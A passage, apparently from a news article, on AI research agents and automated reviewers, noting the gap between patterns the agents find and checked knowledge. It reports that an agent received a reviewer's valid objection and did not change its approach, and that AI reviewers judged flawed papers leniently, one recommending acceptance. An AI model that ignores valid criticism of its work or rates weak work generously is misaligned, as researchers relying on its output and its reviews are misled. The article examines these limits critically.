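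But the 117 hours don't include the syntheses. Some can be checked by reading more, whereas finding out whether salvage protects a mouse's brain would take a new experiment. Gustavo Sudre, a researcher at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge". The search that found ART took 21 hours, but Anthropic's scientists still don't know what ART does.

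Automated reviewers might reduce the work of checking these explanations. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer pointed out that testing six signals couldn't show that no signal works, which was also Nguyen's main objection. The agent received this criticism but didn't change its approach. A person who read the same review might have spotted the problem in minutes.

It isn't clear how far to trust such reviews. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft but usually recommended only a weak rejection, while the human experts rejected the papers firmly. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the stricter reviewers recognise bad research or would reject good research too.
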